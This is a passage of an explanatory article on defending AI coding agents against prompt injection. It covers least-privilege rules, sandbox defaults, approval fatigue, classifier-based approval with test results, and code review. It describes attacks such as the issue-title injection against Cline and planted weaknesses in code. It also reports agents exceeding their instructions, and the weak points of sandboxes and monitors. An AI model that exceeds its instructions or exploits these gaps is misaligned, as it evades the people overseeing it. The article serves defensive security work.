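By the rule that David C takes from Willison and Bista, a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. If several people wrote parts of the context, the strict version leaves only what all of them may do:

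```
allowed = rights of the user ∩ rights of author 1 ∩ rights of author 2 ∩ ...
```

In the attack on Cline, the stranger who wrote the issue title could read the public code and write in the issue, but had no right to run commands on the build server. Under the rule, Claude could still have searched the code and posted a first answer, which was the purpose of the job, but it would have had no shell in which to install the package.

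The rule causes almost no difficulty here, because the task needs no privileges that the stranger lacks. It causes much more when a developer asks an agent to fix a private program with the help of a public web page. The page's author has no right to read the program, so the agent would lose access to the program as soon as it opened the page. Telling the agent to ignore the page wouldn't restore that access, because the text would still be in its context.

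*Agentic AI and Security* suggests dividing such work into separate sessions. In the first, an agent examines the private code and writes down what it needs to know. In the second, an agent that can search the web but not see the code looks for the answers and saves them in a file. In the third, an agent uses the file to write the fix. The developer reads the files between sessions, which is important because the file of answers may repeat an attacker's instruction. The rule, applied strictly, would also lower the third agent's privileges. FIDES automates part of this judgement with policies on labelled data.

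GitHub limits whose text reaches its cloud agent. Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes hidden HTML comments. But the agent still reads packages and other code that outsiders wrote.

### What coding agents do by default

The makers of coding agents made different choices in 2026, according to their own documentation.

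| Agent | Sandbox for commands | Network access for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the developer's machine | On, with changes limited to the workspace | Off |
| Codex cloud | Container on OpenAI's servers | Off once the agent starts |
| Cursor | On, with changes limited to the workspace | Off, or limited to a standard list |
| Zed | On, with changes limited to the project | Off |
| Copilot cloud agent | Environment on GitHub's servers | Limited to a standard list |
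| Copilot on the developer's machine | Optional | Open, even with the sandbox on |
| Claude Code on the developer's machine | Optional | With the sandbox on, new domains need approval |

Cursor describes the network as blocked by default but also lists a mode that permits its standard domains as the default setting, which is why it has two entries. GitHub (2026) released Copilot's local sandbox as a public preview in June. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* confirms that this sandbox allows outgoing connections unless the developer changes the setting. According to GitHub, the sandbox also lets commands use the developer's GitHub login by default. Hostile code inside it could therefore probably change any repository the developer can change.

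A sandbox doesn't cover everything an agent does. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but not its tools for reading and editing files or the outside services connected to it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Sandboxed commands can also read most files on the computer, including those containing passwords, unless the user blocks access. For wider protection, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container or a similar boundary.

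Users can also weaken a sandbox by exempting individual commands. When Cursor's sandbox blocks a command, the user can run it without restrictions and add it to a list of commands that always run that way. Such exceptions are sometimes necessary because ordinary build tools often need unusual access.

Sandboxes reduce how often agents interrupt their users. Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission requests with sandboxing, and Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. In February 2026, a third of requests on supported systems used Cursor's sandbox. These figures don't measure how many attacks the sandboxes prevented. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass its firewall, and both isolation and human oversight have failed in practice.

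### Approving one command at a time

Without a sandbox, an agent can ask the user for approval before it runs a command. The user sees the command but often can't see what it will do. In the attack on Cline and in Mozilla's demonstration, the harmful code arrived only after an ordinary-looking command had started.

People also approve commands by habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most commands were presumably harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

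An experiment described in the later article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on a coding task. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

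The testers were not working on their own computers or code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and used the result to justify changing that product. But the lack of personal risk wouldn't by itself explain the decline within sessions, which is consistent with people no longer reading requests after seeing many of them.

Many users avoid approval requests. About half of the users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and these rules often covered every use of Python. Such a rule has the same weakness as a list of forbidden words. It specifies the interpreter, but the danger depends on the program it runs.

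### A second model as the approver

Since August 2026, auto mode has by default replaced most of these requests in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. A second model, the classifier, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. An attacker's text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, although the agent may copy some of it into a command.

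The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so also requiring a person to approve every request would have added little benefit for so many interruptions.

The classifier did worse in other tests. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In the cases it missed, it often identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The set is small, but its cases are more realistic than tests that use obviously dangerous commands.

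Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks with planted instructions, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so this result is only weak evidence that the classifier works. The test of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex gives a clearer comparison, because attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access and in 5.83% with its own automatic reviewer. The attacks originally targeted an older Claude model, and the browser tasks ran through a connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

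A model that reviews actions can make approval more reliable, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that the arithmetic evaluator does. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-risk changes to working systems themselves.

### Reviewing the finished code

Code review happens later than approval, and the reviewer can see the changed lines and take his time. GitHub requires a person to review and merge its cloud agent's pull requests, and the person who requested the work can't provide a required approval. By default, the project's automatic build jobs don't run on the new code until someone allows them. This matters because a patch may change the build scripts, which could then run with the project's keys.

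A reviewer would probably notice a line that sends a customer list abroad, but a missing check is much harder to spot because no line of code shows that it is missing. The altered log-file function contains `filename.trim()`, which looks like a sensible way to clean up the file name. To spot the missing check, the reviewer has to know that a file name from a visitor can lead outside the log folder, and then look for the code that prevents it.

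A reviewer doesn't see why the model wrote a line of code. GitHub links each of its coding agent's commits to the session log, so a suspicious reviewer can look there for the text that influenced the code. The reviewer could find an explicit instruction, but a poisoned example would look like any other code the agent had consulted.

Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that undoing changes to files doesn't reverse commands that have already run or messages already sent. Reviewing the finished patch therefore comes too late for attacks that happen while the agent is working, so the sandbox has to protect against them.

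### Defences compared across four cases

Suppose the manager's assistant runs its program in a flawless sandbox with no network access. The program can still count the complaints wrongly and give her a false chart. It can also copy customers' names into the chart file, because it is allowed to read the complaints and she is expecting the file. If she publishes the chart, the names become public too. If a model writes the firm's new complaint form and leaves out a check, the sandbox no longer protects the firm once it installs the form on its website.

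The table covers four kinds of harm: a chatbot misuses records in a database, a generated script attacks the server it runs on, a coding agent runs an attacker's program, and a company releases software with a planted weakness. "Stops" means that the defence prevents the harm if it has no flaws and the developer has set it up correctly. None of these defences reliably prevents a false answer.

| Defence | Database chatbot | Script-running application | Coding agent | Planted vulnerability |
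|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among approved functions | Stops unlisted queries | Stops unlisted actions | Too restrictive for most tasks | Too restrictive for most tasks |
| Allow-list of code constructs | Limits | Stops unlisted operations in a narrow language, limits them in a full one | Limits | Untouched |
| Static analysis | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Database permissions and query rewriting | Stops forbidden reading and writing | Limits damage to the database | Limits damage to the database | Limits later damage to the database |
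| Sandbox without network access | Untouched, since the database runs the query | Stops access to other files and direct leaks | Stops access to other files and direct leaks | Untouched |
| Keys kept outside the sandbox | Untouched | Stops theft of keys, but not their use | Stops theft of keys, but not their use | Untouched |
| Short-lived credentials | Untouched | Limits later use of stolen keys | Limits later use of stolen keys | Untouched |
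| Privileges of the text's author | Stops access beyond the author's rights | Stops access beyond the author's rights | Stops access beyond the author's rights, and much useful work | Stops changes by people who may not edit the code |
| Approval of each action | Limits | Limits | Limits | Untouched |
| Code review | Rarely practical | Rarely practical | Limits | Limits |
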